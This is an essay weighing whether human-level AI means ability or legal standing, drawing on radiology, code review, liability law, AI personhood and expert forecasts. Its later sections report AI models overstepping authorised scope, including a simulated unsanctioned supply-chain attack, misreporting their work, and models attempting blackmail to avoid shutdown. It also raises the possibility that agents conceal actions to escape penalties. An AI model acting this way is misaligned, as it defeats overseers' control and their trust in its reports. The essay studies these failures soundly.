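In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". A year later researchers released CheXNet, a model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By February 2026 the FDA had approved 1,357 AI-enabled medical devices, 1,041 of them for radiology, according to *This job has become the ultimate case study* (Eadicicco, 2026).

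Demand for radiologists rose anyway. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that American training programmes offered a record 1,208 positions in 2025, 4% more than the year before. Average pay had reached $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

Much of this is due to the software's limits. Most of the models Mousa describes look for one finding in one type of image, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover a day's work. A model's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points at a hospital other than the one that supplied its training data. One radiologist told her about a model that labels surgical staples as haemorrhages.

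Earlier software for reading mammograms had also done well in trials. Researchers then examined 430,000 screening mammograms from 43 American clinics, seven of which had adopted the software. The seven clinics performed 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. That software was primitive by today's standards, but this result shows why a hospital might sensibly keep its radiologists even when software has an excellent benchmark score.

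Reading scans is also only part of the job. A 2012 study found that staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images. One reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little besides read scans, so the share may be much higher for them.

Rising employment is weak evidence for either explanation, because the number of scans has grown so much. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity on CT scans rose by 98% within a year. American hospitals made the same change in the early 2000s without laying off radiologists, and imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026) adds that the population is ageing and that older people need at least twice as many scans. It also reports that worries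 about liability have helped push imaging to record levels, so fear of lawsuits can create work for radiologists even if it doesn't matter who signs the report.

Some evidence suggests that organisations keep people for their responsibility. Most software on the market is assistive, and when a hospital uses it, the FDA requires a licensed physician to read the scan and sign the report. The FDA allows software to work alone only if the developer shows, among other things, that the program will refuse images it can't handle. Mousa also says that malpractice insurers are reluctant to cover autonomous readings, and that hospitals can't afford to let software sign reports without that cover.

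The insurers' reason is partly about standing, but they also worry that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Suppose a radiologist and a program each misread one scan in a thousand. Her mistakes will probably be scattered over the year, while the program's might all fall in the week after a hospital installs a new scanner. That makes the program riskier to insure, even though its average accuracy is the same. A capability definition could account for this, though most benchmarks report only averages.

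IDx-DR, which screens people with diabetes for eye disease, is one of the few products allowed to work without a doctor reading the image. It comes closest to testing whether organisations keep people for their skill or for their responsibility. But its maker had to satisfy the FDA about its quality and also promises to pay for certain errors, so clinics' use of it can't show whether quality or responsibility mattered more to them.

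### A software company that doubled its output

Ordinary commercial software is a better test because companies can usually release it without a licensed person's approval. Developers submit each change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged into the main code. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

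The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. AI wasn't necessarily responsible for the whole increase. To estimate its share, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she began using AI with that of colleagues whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their preferred model is roughly

log(pull requests) = developer + month + β × (uses AI) + γ × log(1 + AI-written lines so far)

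The first term accounts for lasting differences between developers, and the second for anything that affected everyone in a given month. At April 2026 levels of use, the two AI terms add up to 0.38. Since e^0.38 is about 1.46, the estimated increase from AI is 46%.

The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. Two other methods give average effects of adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither of them significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Pull requests are also a crude measure of output, though they got larger on average, which suggests developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

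Review became the constraint. The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which human reviewers left a written comment fell from 39% to 21%. Human reviewers continued to approve about half of all pull requests without comment.

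When human checking became scarce, the company let nearly a third of its changes through without it. This suggests that the company didn't value a second person's approval for its own sake. The share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise, which may have reassured managers, but this measure would miss problems that develop slowly, such as code becoming hard to maintain.

The company no longer had a second person review the code, but it still kept some responsibility with the developers. Each pull request was submitted under a developer's name, and her manager could ask her about it. The company was unusually keen on AI and put no limit on spending, so a bank might have made a different choice.

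Open-source projects show similar gaps in review, though the causes are less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the contributor formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. The difference disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few prolific people may account for it.

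*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Those from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. The skill and responsibility explanations would both predict the opposite, since outsiders know the code less well and have less reputation to lose in the project. Perhaps the outsiders' changes were simpler, or the maintainers were short of time. Careful review seems to take longer for AI's code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers needed 11.8% more rounds for it, but He and colleagues found no such increase at their company.

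### Two rejected research papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could do a researcher's job. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike the kind it was built to handle. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to processors for experiments. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

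The two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing the rented machines after crashes. But they abandoned their most promising ideas after small, weak tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. Both agents asked AI reviewers for criticism, received many of the same objections the human graders later raised, and mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues also gave one of the questions to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in much the same ways.

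Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the work, and each had already answered the question in their own way, so they may have been less generous than an ordinary reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They released the reviews and most of the material behind them so that others could judge. The experiments couldn't include Anthropic's strongest model, so newer systems might do better.

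The graders' main objections were to hand-picked data, obscure writing and conclusions that didn't follow from the experiments, and none concerned accountability. A laboratory that employs people to avoid these faults is paying for skill. Journals that refuse to list AI as an author would have refused to list the agents however good their papers were, but only a good paper could have shown whether that rule makes a difference.

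### When the signer can't check the work

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system she had little control over goes wrong. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and protects the system's reputation. The safety driver in the Uber crash is a common example. Htin describes a similar problem for social workers who use software to assess families. People blame them for ignoring the data if they override the software and a child comes to harm, but also blame them if they follow it and it discriminates.

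Even experts often miss a machine's mistakes. In a 2004 trial that Mousa describes, 20 breast-screening specialists read mammograms with prompts from a computer, and a different group read the same films without them. The specialists with prompts found barely half of the cancers, while the others found 68%. The gap was widest for cancers the computer had missed, apparently because the specialists took the lack of a prompt as reassurance. The groups may have differed in ability, so the trial alone doesn't prove that the prompts caused the difference. But a 2011 review found that clinicians who received incorrect advice from a system were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision than those who worked without one.

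Attention also fades when a system nearly always works. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. If an AI detects tumours from patterns that humans can't see, even an attentive doctor can't verify its answer by looking at the image.

Checking an AI's findings properly may take up the time the AI was meant to save. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026) that detection software can slow radiologists down because they have to work out which of its findings are real. A hospital that expects faster work therefore encourages its radiologists to check less.

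The threat of a lawsuit may make this worse. Research on mock jurors, reported by AJMC (2026), suggests that people hold a radiologist more liable for missing a disease if she contradicted an AI than if she had no AI. A radiologist who knows this has a reason to agree with the machine even when she has doubts. Researchers quoted in Brown University's *Fault Lines* (2025) found that telling people that AI makes mistakes increases their sympathy for radiologists who contradict it. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up in which 282 people read a hypothetical case, found that hospitals can lower the risk by changing how radiologists use the software.

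If an employer pays someone to sign off on work she doesn't improve, that is strong evidence that it keeps her for her responsibility, but only if it knows she doesn't improve the work. Uber, for example, presumably expected its driver to brake. The evidence would be convincing if an employer recorded how often its reviewers caught errors, found that they almost never did, and kept them anyway.

People can take meaningful responsibility for work only if they keep their skill at it. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice when the machine is wrong. A hospital might therefore have to keep teaching people to read scans long after software reads them better. It would be paying for their skill only because it wanted somebody who could take responsibility for the readings.

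### Warranties, insurance and company liability

An organisation that mainly needs someone to pay for mistakes may not need a responsible employee. Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR, carries product liability insurance and promises to reimburse clinics for damages caused by the software's misclassifications. The promise applies only if the clinic follows the FDA label, which limits the software to good-quality photographs of adults not already diagnosed with the disease. The software refers patients with unusable photographs to an eye specialist, who still has to handle these hard cases.

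Such a warranty also gives the vendor a strong reason to be careful, because a single fault could bring claims from every clinic that uses the product, not just one. But the warranty is also less reliable for this reason, since the claims might exceed what the vendor and its insurer can pay.

Malpractice insurance often requires a human signature as a condition of cover. Mousa says policies now commonly cover only readings "reviewed and authenticated by a licensed physician" and exclude diagnoses that software makes by itself, though she doesn't name the policies she quotes. The insurer Berkley calls its clause an "Absolute AI Exclusion". These exclusions matter because diagnostic errors account for roughly a third of all American malpractice payouts.

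Insurers could change their minds even if the law stays the same. Htin points out that insurers see accident data from many firms and can offer lower premiums to those that take precautions. With enough data, an insurer might set a premium for readings that no doctor has checked, as it already does for doctors. If hospitals then let radiologists go, that would show they had wanted the insurance and not the radiologist's standing.

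A company can also accept the blame itself, as Air Canada had to for its chatbot. According to Mousa's figures, machines make 94% of moderation decisions on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. A wrongly deleted post rarely costs the company much, so it doesn't need to hold a particular person responsible for the decision. A hospital could take the same approach to misread scans, but a single mistake might cost it millions.

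### Susskind's three limits

The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He gives three reasons some might remain, and only part of one depends on responsibility.

The first is comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or plan 20 lessons, while a person can write one report or plan one lesson. In the time it takes to plan a lesson, the machine could write five reports, but the person could write only one. As long as machines are scarce, it is more efficient for the person to plan lessons, although she is worse at both tasks. But her pay might be tiny. If the machine costs $10 an hour, it can plan a lesson for 50 cents, so nobody would pay her more than that for an hour's work. Susskind accepts that wages could fall too low to live on, and in some of his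 models they fall to zero.

People may also prefer a human to do the work. Chess computers have been stronger than any person for decades, yet human chess has become more popular, because spectators care about who is playing as well as the moves. Someone who is dying may want a companion who can feel her distress rather than a machine that only recognises it. Susskind warns that these preferences can change, especially if the machine's results become much better.

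Susskind's third limit is moral. Some people believe a human ought to decide a prison sentence, however well a machine could do it. They may think that only humans can make moral judgements, that only a human can be held accountable, or that a defendant deserves to face a fellow human. Susskind thinks this limit would outlast any improvement in machines only if the belief doesn't depend on results. Someone who wants human judges because they currently make better decisions should eventually change her mind.

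Only the point about accountability concerns standing. People might therefore keep many jobs in Susskind's world without this showing that human-level AI must be able to hold responsibility. To find out whether accountability is why some people insist on a human judge, we could ask them whether they would accept a machine if its owner were liable for every wrongful sentence. Anyone who still refused must have another reason, or want a kind of accountability that money can't provide.

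## Is missing standing a fact about the machine or about the rules?

Until reforms in the nineteenth century, a woman in England or most of the United States generally lost the power to make contracts, own most kinds of property or sue in her own name when she married, under a doctrine called coverture. She got these powers back if her husband died. A shopkeeper was probably no worse at business while she was married than before or after, but she couldn't make a binding promise to pay for a delivery of flour.

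Coverture, the legal doctrine that generally barred a married woman from making contracts in her own name, is a problem for defining human-level AI by standing. If an AI that draws as well as an engineer falls short of human level because it isn't allowed to seal the drawings, then a married woman in 1800 fell short of human level as a shopkeeper. Nearly everyone today would say the law was at fault.

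### Ability without standing, and standing without ability

The same thing happens on a smaller scale when a surgeon moves abroad and is still able to operate but isn't allowed to until she gets a new licence.

Standing can also exist without ability. A newly registered company with no employees can own a van and be sued by a creditor. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) gives stranger examples. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship, and if its owners don't come to court, the court can sell the ship to pay the judgment. The rule is meant to give claimants a defendant within reach when the owners are abroad or hidden behind shell companies. In 2017 New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person, partly to reconcile Māori and Western legal traditions, without claiming that the river is conscious.

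| | Has standing | Lacks standing |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the ability** | A licensed surgeon | The same surgeon waiting for a licence abroad; a married shopkeeper under coverture |
| **Lacks the ability** | A company with no staff; the Whanganui River | A pocket calculator |

The company and the river show only that standing doesn't require a mind. They don't refute the standing definition, because it also requires the ability to do the work, and a company with no staff can't draw a roof. The definition's real problem is that it excludes the surgeon and the shopkeeper, who have all the ability the job needs.

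The AI that drew the school roof belongs beside the surgeon in the table, at least for that task. Moving it down would require making it worse at drawing, but a legislature could move it to the left just by voting. Legislatures can also vote the other way, as Tennessee did in April 2026 when it enacted a law that excludes AI from the meaning of "person" in its code, according to FastDemocracy.

The surgeon still can't fill a surgeon's post until her licence arrives, as a defender of the standing view might point out. But people would describe her as a surgeon whom the rules keep out of work. If only the rules keep an AI out of a job, it seems fair to describe the AI in the same way.

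### What a party needs before anyone can hold it to account

The best reply is that the rules may not be the only reason an AI lacks standing. Coverture was unjust because wives were able to answer for their debts. But hardly anyone objects when courts refuse to hold a five-year-old to a contract, because she doesn't understand what she is promising. A lack of standing sometimes reflects a lack of capacity, so the dispute is partly about whether an AI is more like the wife or the child.

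At least five capacities seem relevant. Someone who answers for her work has to be identifiable as the same party when a complaint arrives months later. She has to remember what she did or have a reliable record of it. She has to stay within her authority and report truthfully what she has done. The prospect of consequences also has to affect her conduct, or there is little point in threatening them. A legislature could declare an AI accountable without making its reports true.

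Memory is among the easiest of these to test. GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, but this may not matter much for accountability. Engineers can't remember every calculation from six years ago either, so they check the file. A complete log of an agent's actions could be better evidence than anyone's memory, if something other than the agent keeps it.

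Engineers can supply part of a persistent identity too. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme in which every registered agent is tied to a legal person and carries a credential that expires. An agent that loses its owner eventually loses its credential, and every system in the scheme then rejects it. A credential is easy to check, but it is much harder to tell whether the agent behind it is still the same one after its developer installs a new model.

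Researchers can also measure how often a system exceeds its authority, though the result depends heavily on the test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack (reaching a target through software the target relies on) in 29.2% of runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

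In some runs, Astra continued even though its instructions explicitly prohibited anything not listed. Sometimes it recognized that an action was out of scope and took it anyway, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had expressly forbidden it. An employee who did this would have understood the limits of her authority and ignored them.

The tests ran without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and AISI noted that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised a simulation. OpenAI's scope test had ranked Sol and Astra in the opposite order. The two tests used different situations, so neither shows how often Astra oversteps in general. An employer would need results from tests on work like their own.

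### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October 2026. It was meant to handle complex work in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, with less human supervision. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the release after internal tests.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, used outside tools when doing so was unsafe, and failed to disclose accurately what it had or hadn't done. It did worse than its predecessor on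 two safety evaluations, but the Journal didn't say which, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Outsiders can't tell how much worse it was without the scores.

These failures concern two of the five capacities. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the same model was also better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is done. Jain said it was difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

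*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) suggests why this might be difficult. Developers reward models for reaching objectives that a computer can check, such as code that passes its tests, and the models learn to backtrack, try alternatives and persist. Arbel and colleagues think this training makes models both able and inclined to pursue goals. A model with that inclination may treat a limit on its authority as another obstacle. This is only a possible explanation for GPT-6.1 Astra's behavior, and OpenAI was still planning to investigate the cause.

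The episode is the best recent evidence for the reply to the coverture objection. No law stopped OpenAI from releasing the model. The company found a fault in the machine, in the qualities someone needs to be trusted with a position of responsibility. The episode also suggests that these qualities don't automatically improve as a system gets better at its tasks.

### Which copy would a sanction reach?

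Testing whether consequences affect an AI's conduct is harder than testing whether it stays within scope, partly because it isn't obvious what to punish. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with a story set in 2030. A man taps "Yes" when Claude offers to speed up his home internet. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model, and sends cheap open-source agents to examine the router. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. By then the open-source agents no longer exist. One Claude authorised the connection, and nobody will say whose Claude it was.

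Arbel and colleagues ask how many AI actors there are in this story. The eighteen Claudes could be one agent, since they started out identical, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) raises similar questions about legal personhood. If a model runs as many instances, which one is the person? If a developer merges two systems, which system's obligations survive?

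A sanction could fall on the instance, the model or the company, with different effects. After the break-in at Hugging Face, deleting the 700 or so agents that joined the attack would have achieved little, because they would have stopped running when the evaluation ended anyway. Retraining or withdrawing the model would also have affected the 500 or so agents that took no part, assuming they ran on the same model, and everyone who used it for something harmless.

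Retraining might well make later versions behave better, but it isn't a deterrent. Deterrence requires an agent that foresees the consequence and changes its plans beforehand. Retraining can work without such foresight, just as a recall can fix a car's faulty brakes. A fine on OpenAI could deter, but it would do so by changing the plans of OpenAI's managers.

Arbel and colleagues think this won't always be enough. They compare AI agents to employees. If a Walmart employee went on a killing spree, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart. The company may have hired him carefully and had no way of knowing his plans, whereas he knew them and could easily have stopped. Similarly, people who use AI agents can't check every decision.

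Arbel and colleagues' solution is a new kind of company, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name. Each of its legal acts would have to carry a digital certificate, so a victim could always trace the act to the A-corp and its human owners. They call this tracing "thin" identity. They use "thick" identity for a stable agent with coherent goals of its own that the law could usefully penalize.

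The A-corp is supposed to produce thick identity because it owns money and computing power, which an AI needs whatever its goals. The AIs in charge would therefore share the certificate only with AIs they trusted, since a copy with different aims could spend everything. A-corps that shared it carelessly would run out of money and close. The survivors would behave like single agents that respond to fines, even if none of the AIs inside them cared about the law.

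The engineer was careful because she could lose her licence. The AI had nothing like that to lose, but the A-corp would have its assets. Suppose an A-corp keeps accounts for small firms, and skipping its checks saves $1,000 in computing but raises the chance of a lawsuit that takes everything it owns by 2 percentage points. If it owns $100,000, skipping the checks costs it $2,000 on average, so it is better off doing them. If it owns only $20,000, the average cost is $400, so it is better off skipping them, even if its clients could lose millions. An A-corp would therefore need a minimum amount of capital, or insurance that costs more after a mistake.

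Even a rich A-corp might respond to the threat of a fine in the wrong way. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which models, under the right conditions, attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down. This is some evidence that a threatened consequence can affect what a model does, but not in a way any court would want. An agent that expects a fine could take more care, or it could hide what it did. GPT-6.1 Astra's reporting failures matter here too, because a false report makes carelessness less likely to be discovered, so the fine deters less.

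Researchers could test this fairly directly by giving an agent a budget it needs for its work, taking part of it away whenever the agent exceeds its authority, and varying the amount taken. If larger penalties led to fewer breaches, with no rise in concealment, that would be good evidence of the fifth capacity. The penalty would also have to apply to new copies of the agent, or the agent could escape it by starting one.

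### A defendant or a moral agent

People who argue about legal personality for AI often mean different things by it. It can be a way to assign liability, so that a victim can sue a defendant that has money. It can also mean recognising something as a moral agent, which can understand reasons and deserve blame. A company is a legal person in the first sense, and people can sue it without deciding whether it deserves blame.

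A third status is that of a moral patient, such as a newborn baby, which others can wrong but can't hold responsible. Medsker and Virmani cite the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who distinguishes moral patients from moral agents, and they think current AI systems are patients at most. Evidence that an AI could suffer would be a reason to treat it well, but it wouldn't show that the AI could hold an engineer's post.

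In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would pay for damage they caused. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant replied later that year, in *Of, for, and by the people*, that the law could give robots this status but shouldn't. They feared that people would use electronic persons to escape liability, and that anyone a robot harmed would have little chance of redress.

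Suppose a delivery firm makes each of its robots a legal person with $10,000 in assets. If a robot injures a cyclist who then needs $500,000 of treatment, she can collect only 2% of it. *Operational Agency* (2026) calls this use of personality a liability shield and argues for tracing an AI's conduct back to the people whose choices it carried out instead. It also cites a European expert group that in 2019 advised against a separate legal personality for AI. The objection is strong, but ordinary shell companies cause the same problem, which governments partly address by requiring insurance.

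*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) argues that a state could almost certainly give AI some kind of legal personality, and that other states would then probably recognize it. Law reform bodies have already suggested a limited form of legal personality for driverless cars, whose behavior neither the owner nor the manufacturer may be able to predict.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the three people behind the A-corp, had earlier proposed giving AIs limited rights for a different reason. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they argue that AIs able to make contracts, own property and sue for damages would gain more from trading with people than from fighting them. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious or deserve anything. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, mentions the worry that property rights would let AI systems legally accumulate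 resources and power. Owning property gives an AI something to lose but also increases what it can do, so the proposal looks safer for systems that have already shown they stay within their authority.

Leibo and colleagues prefer to ask which rights and duties would be useful for a particular AI. They treat personhood as a bundle that societies put together for practical purposes and can take apart, so an AI might be subject to sanctions without having the right to vote. Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. A court could follow the law on ships and seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software.

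*Law at the Speed of AI* would let the same agent's credential expire. This seems simpler because it stops the agent from doing business before it causes harm, but it works only where others check credentials. Where they don't, seizing the agent's money may be the only remedy, if a court can find the money.

Neither approach treats the agent as deserving blame. Leibo and colleagues would object to this wording, because they think all personhood, moral as well as legal, is a status that communities confer. If they are right, no fact about the machine could settle whether it is a person. But the accuracy of its reports would still be a fact about the machine, and a community would presumably want to know it when deciding what status to confer.

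### The states that have said no

Four American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI: Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts related bills in twelve states. Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after April.

Most of these laws and bills cover much more than AI. Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but lets corporations keep theirs. So Idaho doesn't require a legal person to have a mind. Utah's list includes land, weather and astronomical objects. Washington's bill borrows Utah's list. It followed a local vote to give a river legal rights, as The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) recounts.

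Where legislators did have AI in mind, liability was one of their main motives. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsored Ohio's bill, told News From The States that courts should blame the human who did wrong, "not some machine that somebody hid behind". Tennessee's sponsors also worried about AI chief executives and chatbots on ballots, according to the Tennessee House Republican Caucus' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

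A ban on AI personhood goes further than is needed to address the worry about liability. Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood to include obligations as well as rights, so a Utah court apparently couldn't order an AI to pay for harm out of money set aside for the purpose. California took a narrower approach in October 2025. Assembly Bill 316, as described in Random Lengths News' *Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Bills to Protect Children Online From AI* (2025), stops a developer from defending itself by claiming that its AI caused the harm autonomously. This addresses Claggett's worry and leaves the question of AI personhood open.

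Some of the bills present a legal decision as a discovery about machines. A Missouri bill would declare that AI systems "are not capable of bearing fault or liability" (Didonna, 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). Missouri can decide whether AI can bear liability, just as it could make a ship or a river liable. Whether AI can be at fault is a harder question, and a vote can't answer it. Ohio's bill would likewise declare that no AI system is conscious.

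The Regulatory Review criticizes the state measures for having no expiry dates, and suggests that legislators should have to vote again after ten years, or after a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has materially changed. This would suit the rules about consciousness, but a better reason to revisit the liability rules would be evidence that some agents reliably stay within their authority and respond to penalties. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) asks a court to strike down Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026.

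### How much of the standing view survives

The objection from coverture defeats the standing view if that view defines human-level AI by legal recognition. Suppose an AI did the engineer's work as well as she does, kept to its instructions, reported its mistakes and became more careful when it had more to lose. If the licensing board still refused it a seal, the refusal would be a fact about the board. The board might have good reasons, such as wanting a person the state can imprison, but those reasons wouldn't make the AI less capable than the engineer.

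No AI has yet been shown to be in that position. The 2026 tests found failures of scope and reporting that would matter to an employer even if the law imposed no restrictions. A standing definition therefore survives in a weaker form, in which an AI is human-level in a role only if it does the work and has the capacities that make accountability worthwhile. This is close to a capability definition with a longer list of tests. People on both sides could accept it, although it leaves out what matters most to those who want a human to blame.

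One item on the list, having something to lose, is harder to separate from the rules. An AI has little to lose unless the law, or at least a contract between people, gives it something, and until then nobody can observe how it behaves with something at stake. Coverture had the same effect. A wife who couldn't borrow in her own name couldn't build a record of repaying debts, and a lender could then cite the missing record as a reason to refuse her. So as long as the rules prevent any AI from acquiring a record of answering for its work, the lack of one is weak evidence that no AI could answer for its work.

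## How far the choice of definition moves the forecasts

Nearly every published forecast of human-level AI is about what machines will be able to do. No large survey seems to have asked experts when an AI will be allowed to seal the drawings for a school roof, and the best-known surveys tell researchers to ignore questions of that kind. Even when a definition covers only ability, its wording can move the forecast by decades. In the latest AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2042, but the equivalent date for every occupation was 2098.

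A definition that requires AI to hold the responsibility for a job, as well as be able to do it, should give a later date than one that requires only the ability. How much later depends partly on what legislatures and insurers decide, and AI researchers have no special knowledge of that.

### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Of these, 1,714 answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 answered a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), which arrives when, for any occupation, machines could be built to do it better and more cheaply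 than human workers.

For both questions, respondents had to set aside adoption and the advantages of being human, such as eligibility for a jury. These instructions exclude only standing, meaning other people's willingness to recognise the machine. A machine could therefore count as HLMI even if no state would license it and no insurer would cover it. But respondents should still have counted some of the faults that worry people who stress responsibility, because a machine that exceeds its authority or misreports what it has done isn't doing the job better than a good employee.

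| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The dates for the first three surveys come from the peer-reviewed version of the paper, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published under the same title in October 2025. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the most recent survey, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, reports the survey's dates. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, long before Astra. About 10% of those invited replied. Employees of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish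 less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

AI Impacts calculated these dates from three pairs of years and probabilities that each researcher gave, such as a 10% chance by 2030. It fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year at which the average reached 50%. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The fitting probably matters more for FAOL, because its date is 93 years away and half the researchers gave probabilities for fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead.

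The average probability also rises much faster for HLMI than for FAOL. In the 2023 forecasts, it reaches 10% in 2027 for HLMI and in 2037 for FAOL, only ten years apart. Between the 10% and 50% dates, it rises by about two percentage points a year for HLMI and about half a point a year for FAOL. If everyone had been five points more confident, the 50% date would have been two or three years earlier for HLMI and about ten years earlier for FAOL. The 69-year gap between the 50% dates therefore makes the disagreement look bigger than it is, but the disagreement is still big. For 2047, the average probability was 50% for HLMI and perhaps 15% to 20% for FAOL.

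### Why the two dates are so far apart

Judging by the definitions alone, the two dates should be close. Machines that can do every task better than people can presumably do every occupation too. Read literally, FAOL is even slightly easier to reach, because it requires only that the machines could be built.

A job may be more than its tasks, as the engineer's is. Asked about the AI Impacts result, a member of the team behind a different expert survey said it is "reasonably disputed" that tasks and occupations are equivalent. But a researcher who thinks they differ still has to explain why machines would need another 69 years to do the rest of the job.

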